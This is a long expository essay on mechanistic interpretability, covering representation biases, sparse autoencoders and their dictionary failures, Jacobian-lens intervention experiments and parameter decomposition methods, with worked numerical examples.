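The rest comes from the different ways to compute a nonlinear feature. For instance, the difference and counting networks compute the same function on zeros and ones but have different hidden activity. A regression on the final answer alone can miss such intermediate results, so Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance explained by all 16 possible patterns of the four relevant inputs. This alone left a large gap, but when they also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and sometimes the hard feature explained slightly more variance.

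So the 5 percent figure partly reflects a narrow definition of representing the hard feature. If the network computes a parity from several partial results, those partial results are representations too, and an advocate of representations would want to count them.

Features present in 10 percent of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them. In transformers, features that the network had to produce earlier in its output sequence generally explained more variance in the layers near the output.

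The bias towards simple features is common but not universal. In one set of image experiments, ordinary convolutional networks favoured colour, the easiest feature. Residual networks, which also have shortcut connections between layers, learned colour first too but ended up favouring shape. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, reversed the bias in some fully trained networks, depending on the optimiser. *Representation biases* says the bias generally persists under dropout, but the original results were less consistent than that.

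### What the usual analyses miss

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations vary most, and researchers often keep only the first few. When Lampinen and colleagues kept two components in one of their trained networks, its accuracy remained perfect on the easy feature but was no better than chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature recovered only when they kept at least four components. When they trained networks on more easy features, the hard feature moved to later components, from the third with one easy feature to the sixth with four. A researcher who plotted only the first two components would see two neat clusters and might conclude that the network computes only one feature.

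Regression has the same weakness when researchers use a model's activations to predict those of a brain or another network. A model containing only the easy feature could predict over half the variance in the network above. *Representation biases* also questions using the similarity between two people's brains as a ceiling on how well any model could do. Two brains may compute the same hard feature in ways that do not predict each other, in which case a model can reach the ceiling without containing that feature.

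Representational similarity analysis compares systems by whether they treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. By this measure, a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Some networks trained on the same hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. Braun, Grant and Saxe found a related problem in linear networks. How well one network's activity predicted another's depended more on the type of solution than on whether the two computed the same function.

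Researchers still use the variance or size of activations to measure importance. *ICON decomposition* (2026) introduces a method for finding the concepts an image classifier relies on and tests it against a "ground truth" defined as each concept's share of activation variance. By that standard, the easy feature above would be about ten times as important as the hard one. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) explicitly assumes that the size of a feature's activation reflects its importance, and lists cases where this fails, such as when later layers combine features nonlinearly.

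### Computing on encrypted data

*Representation biases* gives homomorphic encryption as a more extreme example of a system whose activity is a poor guide to its function. This kind of encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and only someone with the key can read it.

A toy version of a scheme that van Dijk and others published in 2010 shows how this works. Choose a secret odd number as the key, say 101. To encrypt a zero or a one, add a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. To decrypt, divide by 101 and check whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0). Two encryptions of 1 might be

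$$1 + 4 + 7 \times 101 = 712, \qquad 1 + 6 + 4 \times 101 = 411$$

Their sum is 1,123, which leaves the remainder 12. This is even, so it decrypts to 0, which is 1 + 1 modulo 2. Their product is 292,632, which leaves the remainder 35 and decrypts to 1, as 1 × 1 should. From these two operations and a constant 1 one can build any logic circuit. In this code, one can compute the hard feature from the experiment by adding four encrypted numbers. (Real schemes use enormous numbers, so that guessing the key is infeasible, and take extra steps to stop the random parts from building up and corrupting the remainder.)

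Someone without the key can't tell what 712 stands for. It is an even number that encrypts a 1, and the same bit could have produced many other numbers. Yet each intermediate result decrypts to the value that the ordinary calculation would have had at that step. The case therefore shows only that a system can compute without representations that an observer can read, not that it can compute without any representations.

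The encryption example also separates two tests that people often conflate. Lampinen and colleagues adopt a pragmatic view, on which activity counts as a representation if an observer can reliably decode its content and if changing it changes behaviour in the expected way. Without the key, an observer can't decode 712 but can still flip the bit by adding 1, since 713 leaves the remainder 6. The observer can also see which additions and multiplications the machine performs, and so can tell that it is computing a parity without knowing any of the values. This supports the explanatory reading in principle, because the steps explain something here that the readable contents don't. But homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such computational overhead may push learning systems towards simpler formats.

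### Weighting representations by their use

Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether the representations they had measured affect the network's answers. For each feature, they took the difference between the activations predicted when the feature is present and when it is absent, and added or subtracted multiples of this difference. This let them flip the network's answer about the hard feature on every test input without changing any answer about the easy one, and vice versa. Only extremely large changes affected the answers about the other feature. Flipping the answers about the hard feature took smaller changes than flipping those about the easy one, as it would in the example with the values 3 and 1. The hard feature's representation took up 5 percent of the variance, but it was specific to that feature and the network used it, so the experiments don't show that representations are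 unreal.

The mistake is assuming that variance measures importance. Someone who thinks representations are more fundamental can drop that assumption and weight activity by its effect on the output. In the small example, multiplying the values 3 and 1 by the outgoing weights 1/3 and 1 makes the two features equal. The same approach should work in the last hidden layer of the trained network. That layer has 64 neurons but feeds only two outputs, so at most two directions in it can affect the answers, and the outgoing weights specify both. An analysis that starts from those weights would find the hard feature as easily as the easy one.

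I think this reply succeeds, but it makes a representation's importance depend on what later layers do with it, which is most of what the explanatory reading claims. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) similarly separates information that can be decoded from information that later steps use. It cites evidence that an object's category can be decoded from activity across much of the human visual system, but that only some of this activity predicts how people categorise the object. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) ranks claims about features on six levels. The lowest is that activations statistically encode a feature, and the fifth is that changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.

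Measuring use is harder in earlier layers, where the effect of a change depends on the other activations. In parity, for example, switching on the input $W$ changes the answer from even to odd half of the time and from odd to even the other half, so its average effect is zero even though it changes the answer every time. An analysis therefore has to measure the size of each effect, regardless of direction, before averaging.

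Interventions also test only the candidates that someone has thought of, and researchers often find these with the same methods that favour high-variance features. *Representation biases* adds that a strong intervention on one feature can overwhelm the contribution of another, so that the first appears to be the only cause. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), fifteen features that respond selectively to names explained 30.7 percent of the variance in a language model's activations at one position, compared with 99.7 percent for the full dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. We can't tell from the size of the unexplained variance whether it contains anything essential to the model's choice of name.

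Variance may be a better guide to a feature's importance in ordinary networks than in these experiments, which deliberately made easy and hard features equally important. Lampinen and colleagues cite concurrent work by Fel and others on residual networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, as broadly compatible with their own. Those networks tended to learn simpler features earlier, but these features also tended to matter more to the networks' decisions.

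## Sparse autoencoders: features of the activations or features of the model

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) has been the main tool for finding representations in language models. It makes a good test case because, in the standard design, it learns only from the activations at one layer. It should find the network's representations if activations alone are enough to identify them. But if what a state represents depends on what the network computes with it, an SAE may find features that the network doesn't use.

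### How an SAE splits up activations

Let $x$ be the vector of activations at one point in a language model, usually in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. An SAE converts $x$ into a list $f$ of latents, which are non-negative numbers that are mostly zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

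The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and in some designs small positive ones too. Each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a sum of a few directions plus a constant. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, a paper that Sharkey co-wrote, give the main terms of the training loss as

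$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda S(f)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. Because this error is squared, training favours high-variance features, regardless of their importance to the model. $S$ measures how many latents are active, or how strongly, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Dictionaries usually have many more latents than the activation space has dimensions. For example, Leask and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 98,304 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions. Researchers then label each latent by looking at the texts that activate it.

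This method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which has a weak and a strong form. The weak form holds that networks represent some features as directions in activation space, and a lot of evidence supports it. The strong form holds that networks represent everything they compute with as directions. SAE research often also assumes monosemanticity, meaning that each direction stands for a single concept people can understand. Together, the strong form and monosemanticity imply that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model.

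There are good reasons to doubt this combination. A direction might hold a counter for an internal procedure, and the counter would make sense only to someone who already understood the procedure. A network can also follow a rule without any state that stands for the rule, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. For example, the chess program AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it selects a move because of a long search, some state must record the choice, but perhaps none records the reason.

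Explanations in terms of features also risk a regress. If a network recognises Arabic using an Arabic feature, something must still compute that feature, so these explanations have to end in steps that no further feature explains. This is close to Sharkey's view that representations result from computations. However, it counts only against the strong form, since the weak form allows a network to do some of its work through explicit representations and the rest tacitly.

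### Four ways to find the wrong features

In January 2025, two interpretability researchers argued that decomposing activations in isolation is likely to find features of the activations, which explain statistical patterns in them, rather than features of the model, which its computations use. They supported this with four kinds of toy example.

**Patterns the model doesn't use.** Suppose a network adds two inputs, and in all its data the second input is the square of the first. The inputs then lie on a parabola, and an SAE may learn separate latents for different parts of it. But the parabola is a property of the data, and no step in the network depends on it. The network would add 2 and 0, which is not on the parabola, in the same way as 2 and 4, which is.

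An SAE may learn a different dictionary from the one the model uses. Suppose the activations lie along a curve in a ten-dimensional space. An SAE with 500 latents might divide the curve into 500 short segments, while later layers might use 100 directions that approximate most of the curve coarsely and a few crucial stretches finely. The activations don't indicate which stretches are crucial. Such curves occur in practice. For example, SAEs trained on the input to GPT-2 small's first layer find a set of latents for a word's position in the text.

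A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can miss how a network composes its representations from parts. Suppose a network represents blue and red squares and circles, and later layers read the colour and the shape separately. With one coordinate each for blue, red, square and circle, a blue square is (1, 0, 1, 0). An SAE with four latents could learn the two colours and two shapes, with two latents active for each object, or the four combinations, with only one active. Both dictionaries reconstruct every object perfectly, so the sparsity penalty favours the combinations, even though the network uses the parts.

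**By-products of a calculation.** Consider a network that computes the square of a whole number from 0 to 3:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x-1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x-2), \quad y = h_1 + 2h_2 + 2h_3$$

For the input 3, the hidden activations are 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 9. The output depends only on the activations' position along the direction (1, 2, 2), so adding (2, −1, 0) to them doesn't change the output. Yet (1, 2, 2) isn't prominent in the activations, which vary most along a direction about 36 degrees away from it.

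Here one can look at the outgoing weights. This would be much harder in a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions in superposition, using ten neurons for each. Each function would occupy its own ten-dimensional subspace, in which perhaps only one direction mattered, and the subspaces would overlap. An SAE could find many directions in them that seem related to the right subject but interact with the next layer in complicated ways.

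### Objections and replies

Some critics replied that steering already solves the problem. Researchers can change a feature and check whether the output changes as expected, and the parabola would fail this test. The two researchers answered that steering gives some evidence of a feature's effects, but that a direction merely close to one the model uses would have similar effects. It is also unclear what effect a steered feature should ideally have.

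Another critic argued that a dictionary with "red square" and "red circle" has the right concepts at a different level of detail, since one can find out what red does by adding up what those two latents do. The researchers replied that the same defence would work for individual neurons, which preserve the activations perfectly and can produce any feature in the right mixture. They added that finding the right mixture is the whole purpose of a decomposition. The critic answered that people can understand "red square" but not a list of neuron values, so an SAE is a useful translation even if it doesn't reproduce the model's own vocabulary.

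This is a fair defence of SAEs as tools, but it gives up the claim that they find the features the model uses.

A third response was to use information from later layers. In the squaring network, the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden activations is exactly (1, 2, 2). The two researchers agreed, since their point was that finding the features requires the later computation as well as the activations. They favoured methods that use several layers, but doubted that the existing versions would solve all four problems. For example, an SAE variant trained to predict a layer's output from its input would still find segments of the parabola if the layer only rotated it. They also mentioned decomposing the weights directly, which Sharkey's group later did.

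Studying the weights alone is not enough either, because they may show that a network separates class A from class B, but not whether A is "safe" and B is "dangerous". Someone has to look at the inputs to learn that. The researchers also conceded that their examples are not decisive. The examples show that activations at one layer can fail to determine which features a model uses, but not how often SAEs go wrong on real language models.

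### What would count as a leak

Describing a network in terms of SAE features means stating which features are active, what each stands for, and how each affects later steps. The description is a leaky abstraction if it predicts the wrong behaviour when someone changes a feature or gives the network new inputs.

However, a failed prediction may only mean that the dictionary is poor. Suppose an SAE learns latents for blue squares, red squares and blue circles from data that contain no red circles. If the coordinates stand for blue, red, square and circle, the activation for a red circle is (0, 1, 0, 1). Since latents can't be negative, the best reconstruction (ignoring the constants) is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is half of every colour and shape. A description based on this dictionary fails completely on red circles, although the network handles them correctly. But a dictionary of two colours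 and two shapes reconstructs them exactly, so this network can still be described in terms of representations.

Representation itself is therefore leaky only if the failures remain under every reasonable dictionary. This is difficult to establish because nobody can try them all, and, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, there is no list of the true features to check a dictionary against. We also have to exclude trivial repairs, such as a dictionary with one entry for every activation in the training data, which would reconstruct those activations perfectly but predict nothing about new ones.

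### Most of the anomalies are faults of the dictionary

*Feature splitting* occurs when one latent in a small SAE becomes several in a larger one. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier example in which a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, splits into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. The broad and narrow descriptions can both be true, just as an animal can be both a dog and a greyhound. Splitting is evidence against a single correct dictionary, but it isn't a failed prediction.

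Small dictionaries also omit some features that larger ones capture. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents and found that 657 latents in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". When it is active, the smaller SAE's squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the increase in the larger SAE. Adding such latents to the smaller SAE generally improved its reconstructions, so its dictionary had been missing information present in the activations.

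*Feature absorption* does involve failed predictions. Suppose one latent stands for words that begin with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the SAE can activate one fewer latent by building "begins with L" into the direction for "lion". The general latent then stays off for "lion" while working for most other L words, so someone relying on its label would wrongly expect it to be active on "lion". *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured the absorption of first-letter features in several language models and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

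To detect absorption, researchers first train a linear classifier to find the direction for a letter, then count the cases in which the SAE's best latents for that letter miss it (*Tree SAE*, 2026). The test depends on a direction that works where the latents fail, which suggests that absorption is again a problem with the dictionary. The problem comes from the sparsity penalty.

*Non-atomic latents* like the blue square also occur in practice. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 latent directions of a first one. The second SAE used about four of its latents to represent each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options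 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

The parts explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may contain something that its parts don't. The result also doesn't show whether the model uses the whole or the parts. One could test this by removing the German part and asking the model about Einstein's nationality and his physics. If only the answers about nationality changed, the model would be using the parts separately.

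Feature geometry is more of a problem for the strong hypothesis. Leask and colleagues cite a finding that a cluster of GPT-2 latents for the days of the week reconstructs activations that form a cycle. A list of seven labels omits this cyclic order and would not help predict how a network works out what day comes three days after Friday. Treating the circle as a single two-dimensional feature would repair the description. This contradicts the idea that every feature is one direction, but the circle is still a representation, and as in the modular addition case, it does not determine which algorithm the network uses.

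The results on practical tasks are mixed. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests from the activations of the language model Gemma 2. They tested their classifiers on new datasets and on new jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. An ordinary linear classifier scored 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. No single SAE latent could fit even the training examples. Classifiers that used around 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts.

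This is partly because the SAE discards relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the SAE's reconstructions, its score fell by 0.048 on the new prompts but by only 0.002 on the ordinary test set. The original activations did contain a direction that worked on new inputs, so this too looks like a fault of the dictionary. But a classifier can succeed with information that the model does not use. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may have no simple concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no small set of latents for it.

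SAEs did help them clean their data. One latent responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such spurious clues about as well with simpler methods.

These anomalies show that reconstructing activations sparsely is a poor way to find the features a model uses, as predicted in the January 2025 argument. None of them shows that representation itself is leaky.

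### Predictions that succeed

A sceptic about representations needs to explain the successes of the weak hypothesis. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists earlier work in which SAE features helped to remove bias from classifiers, and in which switching off features worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when there was little labelled data. It adds that these studies each examine a single example and vary in how rigorously they compare methods.

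Attribution graphs, which Anthropic's researchers published in 2025, extend this from single features to chains of them. They use transcoders, the SAE variant mentioned above that predicts a layer's output from its input. Each active latent is a node, and an edge measures how much one latent contributed to another on a particular prompt. If a "spider" latent has the value 2 and each unit of it adds 1.5 to an "eight" latent, the edge between them has weight 3. Researchers can then change a latent and check whether the effect spreads as the graph predicts. The graph describes a computation, but its nodes are representations. It also covers only one prompt, so it doesn't show what a latent would do on others.

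The most extensive interventions are in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. It identifies representations by their average effect on what the model might later say. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activation $h_\ell$ at one position affects the final layer at that position and later ones, and averaged over a thousand prompts:

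$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying this matrix by the weights that turn the final layer into scores for tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model handles as units) gives one direction per token. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens, and they call the activations that can be built from a few of its directions the J-space.

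The main experiment swaps two of these directions. If an activation has the coordinates 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", the swap makes them 0.5 and 3 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Given a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8, but after the swap it answers 6. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. On 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, random swaps like this produced the appropriate new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

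Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model represents the animal first and uses it to work out the number. If the "ant" direction simply contained some "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The researchers also found directions for the intermediate concepts with a separate method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part made up only about 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent, or 6 percent when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values.

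These predictions from representations held up under intervention, as the test for leaks requires. But the lens finds its directions by following their effects through the later layers, so the results don't show that studying activations in isolation works. If anything, they support using the model's computations to find its representations.

The swaps also fail fairly often. In one test the researchers swapped countries, months, animals or number words across 16 kinds of question, such as replacing "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, especially among number words. The model may represent small numbers along directions that the lens doesn't capture,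 which would be another fault of the dictionary, or it may handle them outside the J-space.

A more revealing failure came from eight short passages whose language the text never names. In the example below, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations for the question:

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
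| Name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

The "Spanish" direction was active in all of these tasks. Someone who labelled it "the language of the passage" would have expected the continuation to switch to French. Something similar happened with the model's count of the characters in a line of text. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the number it reported from 46 to 65, but did not move the line breaks when it continued the text.

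Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that the France swap works across several questions because the model uses one shared representation to answer them all; if it used a separate copy for each question, the edit would have changed at most one answer. By the same reasoning, the Spanish case suggests that the model continues a text using another copy of the language's representation, or a tacit process in which no single state represents the language.

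If researchers find another copy, and changing it makes the model continue in French, then the leak was only a gap in the list of representations. If they search thoroughly and find none, this case will be a better candidate for a real leak than any of the SAE anomalies. But even a complete list would have two entries for the language of the passage, with the same content but different effects. To predict the effect of changing one, we would still need to know which later steps use it.

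## Parameter decomposition: splitting a network into mechanisms

Parameter decomposition starts from the steps in a network's computation instead of a list of its representations. Sharkey and his collaborators developed three versions between January 2025 and April 2026, and the latest works on a small language model. The results are a practical test of the idea that mechanisms are a network's basic units.

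### What makes a good split

The components must meet the three conditions in Sharkey's definition of a mechanism: they add up to the network's parameters, few of them are necessary for any one input, and each is simple. In the latest version, Bushnaq and colleagues also require that removing the unnecessary components, wholly or partly and in any combination, does not change the output.

The basic piece is a subcomponent, which belongs to a single weight matrix $W$ and has the simplest form a matrix can take, a column vector $U$ times a row vector $V^\top$:

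$$W \approx \sum_c U_cV_c^\top$$

Given an activation $x$, the subcomponent computes the number $V^\top x$, which measures how strongly $x$ points along $V$, and outputs that multiple of $U$. So it reads one direction of activity and writes another. For example, one can split a two-by-two matrix into subcomponents A and B:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{A} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{B}$$

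| Activation | A reads | A writes | B reads | B writes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 4, 2 | 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 2 |
| 1, −1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 | 2, −2 | 2, −2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 2, 1 | 1 | 1, −1 | 3, 0 |

If the layer receives only multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1), it needs just one subcomponent for each input. The zero in the bottom left of the matrix is the sum of 1 from A and −1 from B, so both subcomponents use a connection that appears to be missing. The method therefore looks for vectors in parameter space instead of sorting individual weights into groups.

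The split also depends on the data. Splitting the matrix by column gives two other subcomponents, which read the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). They add up to the same matrix and are just as simple, but processing either (1, 1) or (1, −1) requires both of them. If the layer received only multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1), splitting by column would be better.

A commenter under *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* worried that two unrelated mechanisms might both need the full strength of the same weight, and that the decomposition would then collapse into one component containing the entire network. If both mechanisms need a connection with weight 1, two components that each contain it would add up to 2 instead of 1. However, a third component could hold the shared connection and be necessary whenever either mechanism is. The decomposition would collapse only if the mechanisms shared nearly everything.

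### Why the test covers every combination

One could test a split by keeping only the components deemed necessary for each input and comparing the output with the original network's. Bushnaq and colleagues show that a lookup table would pass this test. The table would have one component for each training input, which gives the right output for that input alone. It would also have a component that makes the total equal the network's true parameters and is labeled unnecessary for every input.

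A network that adds two numbers, $y = x_1 + x_2$, has weights (1, 1). If the training inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 3), the right answers are 2 and 4. The weights can be split into the components P = (2, 0), Q = (4, 0) and R = (−5, 1), which add up to (1, 1).

| Components kept | Weights | Output for 1, 1 | Output for 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q and R | 1, 1 | 2 | 4 |
| P only | 2, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Q only | 4, 0 | 4 | 4 |
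| P and Q | 6, 0 | 6 | 6 |

P alone gives the right answer for the first input, and Q alone for the second. But neither uses $x_2$, and on a new input such as (2, 5) they output 4 and 8, while the network outputs 7. This decomposition fails the requirement about combinations. If Q were unnecessary for the input (1, 1), leaving it on while removing R would not change the output, but doing so changes it to 6.

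Researchers need the same requirement to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole network. If one set of components explains the network's output on one input and another set explains its output on a second, the two sets together should explain both outputs. The requirement also counts components as necessary when they cancel each other. If one adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output.

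### Three versions of the method

Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in January 2025. For every input, the method runs the network and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then runs the network again with only the highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the original output. Other terms in the training loss make the components add up to the true parameters and keep the rank of their matrices low. (A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions it can write.)

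Each component was as long as the full parameter vector, so storing one took as much memory as the whole network. The researchers also had to choose how many components to keep per input. In their toy models, they could search for the number that recovered the known mechanisms, but this is impossible when nobody knows the mechanisms.

Gradients were a further weakness, because they measure the effect of a tiny change, which can differ greatly from the effect of removal. Suppose a model divides its attention between two words with scores of 10 and 0, so the first receives 99.995 percent. The gradient implies that lowering the first word's score to 0 would reduce its share by about 0.05 percentage points, but the share would actually fall to 50 percent. Gradients can also overstate the effect of removal, as Filan illustrated with a car in episode 41 of AXRP. Pressing the brake pedal slightly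 always slows the car down, so a gradient would count the brakes as in use even when nobody is braking. Sharkey replied that the gradient is only meant to approximate removal, and that removing the brakes makes no difference while nobody is braking.

Stochastic parameter decomposition followed later in 2025. It used rank-one subcomponents, which take much less memory, and replaced gradients with a second network that predicts how important each subcomponent is for an input. This causal importance, $g$, lies between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

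$$m = g + (1-g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

The number $r$ is random. An importance of 1 keeps the subcomponent fully on, while an importance of 0 lets the mask take any value from 0 to 1. Training pushes the importances down while keeping the masked network's output close to the original network's.

But random masks rarely produce the worst combination. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without searching for bad combinations, they could later find removals of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents that made the model perform worse than random. Their adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) therefore adds an optimiser to search for the most damaging values of $r$, and trains the subcomponents to withstand them.

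VPD also discourages subcomponents from doing two unrelated jobs. The weights for two mechanisms can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix, and if the network never uses both at once, the older penalty doesn't favor separating them. The new penalty grows slightly faster than in proportion to how often a subcomponent is used. Up to a constant factor, it is $n\log_2(1+n)$ for a subcomponent that is fully necessary at $n$ places in the data. This gives 25.4 for one subcomponent that is necessary at eight places, but a total of 18.6 for two that are each necessary at four.

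### What the toy models tested

Braun and colleagues tried the attribution-based version on three small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One was the superposition model of Elhage and colleagues, which squeezes its inputs into fewer dimensions and then rebuilds them:

$$\hat{x} = \max(0,\; W^\top Wx + b)$$

Each column of $W$ holds the weights for one input. When only one input is active, setting the other columns to zero makes little difference, so each column counts as a mechanism. With five inputs and two hidden dimensions, the method recovered the columns as separate components. It also worked with 40 inputs and ten hidden dimensions. It was very sensitive to its settings in both cases.

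Another network computed 100 functions of the form $\max(0, x)$ with only 50 neurons by spreading each function over several of them. The last network also spread its functions over several layers. In each case the method found a component for every function, up to a small error.

Filan objected that these tests seemed to be about representation. In all of them, each mechanism belongs to one input feature, so a method that found only features would give much the same answer. A real network might need five mechanisms to represent one thing, or have mechanisms that represent nothing in particular. Sharkey shared the worry. His team had started with cases where mechanisms and representations coincide because the right answer is easiest to know there. They had also built a network by hand that performs several steps, but the gradients did not work well on it.

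Later work partly answers this objection. Bushnaq and colleagues report that parameter decomposition has found induction heads in a small transformer. These attention heads use more than one step to continue a repeated sequence. They find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to the token that followed it.

The rotation between squeezing and expanding that Sharkey described to Filan would be a purer test. A quarter turn in two dimensions, for example, splits into two rank-one pieces:

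$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Almost every activation, including (2, 1), requires both pieces. The split is also arbitrary, because turning both reading directions by the same angle gives an equally good pair. Sharkey therefore wanted the method to return the rotation as a single component, alongside separate components for squeezing and expanding each input.

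VPD can't do this directly because its subcomponents have rank one. But an optional clustering step merges subcomponents that are usually necessary at the same time, which should reassemble the rotation. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used this step because they could usually interpret the subcomponents individually.

### Steps that never switch off

Merging components that are always active together can combine mechanisms that should be kept separate. Filan pointed out that a car's steering wheel and speedometer are both in use whenever the car is driving. Describing them as one component is no more complicated than describing them as two, so the method might merge them. Sharkey answered that this depends on which function of the car one wants to explain. If the function is to transport someone, and the driver ignores the speedometer, removing it shows that it is separate. He agreed with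 Filan that the method needs inputs varied enough to tell the mechanisms apart.

Some networks may have no such inputs. Filan's example was a three-layer network in which every layer uses all its dimensions on every input. Sharkey replied that if the network's neurons never switch off, it applies the same linear transformation to every input, so it would not be very useful.

A modular addition network applies much the same procedure to every pair of numbers. We would naturally describe a Clock network as several copies of one algorithm, one for each frequency. But all the frequencies contribute to every answer, so favoring few components per input does not help separate them. Parameter decomposition could still separate the embeddings of individual numbers, since the network looks up only two at a time. It might also separate groups of hidden neurons that are off for some inputs. But every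 input requires multiplying two positions on a circle, so that step could end up in one large component with everything else that is always on. Researchers would then still have to work out what that component does.

Bushnaq and colleagues accept this limit. They assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, and say that a network without this property could not be decomposed into separate functional units.

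### A small language model

Language models are more promising, because most of what they have learned is irrelevant to any particular sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their small four-layer model on the Pile, a large collection of text, and decomposed its 24 non-embedding weight matrices. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which were in use after training. On average, 205 of these were needed at each position in a text.

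The table shows how well the model predicts text with different sets of subcomponents. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same error.

| What is left on | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Necessary ones, with the rest masked at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
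| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey claimed that parameter decomposition can't miss any mechanisms, because the components must add up to the whole network. A commenter replied that one might explain many components and still be left with a large one that nobody can explain, so he didn't see how this differed from older methods. In VPD, little remains after subtracting the subcomponents from the weights, since leaving out the remainder raises the error by only 0.01. Most of the lost performance comes from removing parts that the method classifies as unnecessary.

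Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four of the model's MLP layers, the layers of neurons that alternate with attention. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the prediction error less, whether they counted parts per matrix, per layer or by parameter count. But they had trained VPD to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to preserve each layer's output. VPD's advantage disappeared when they used matching objectives, although VPD still performed better when the training and testing objectives differed.

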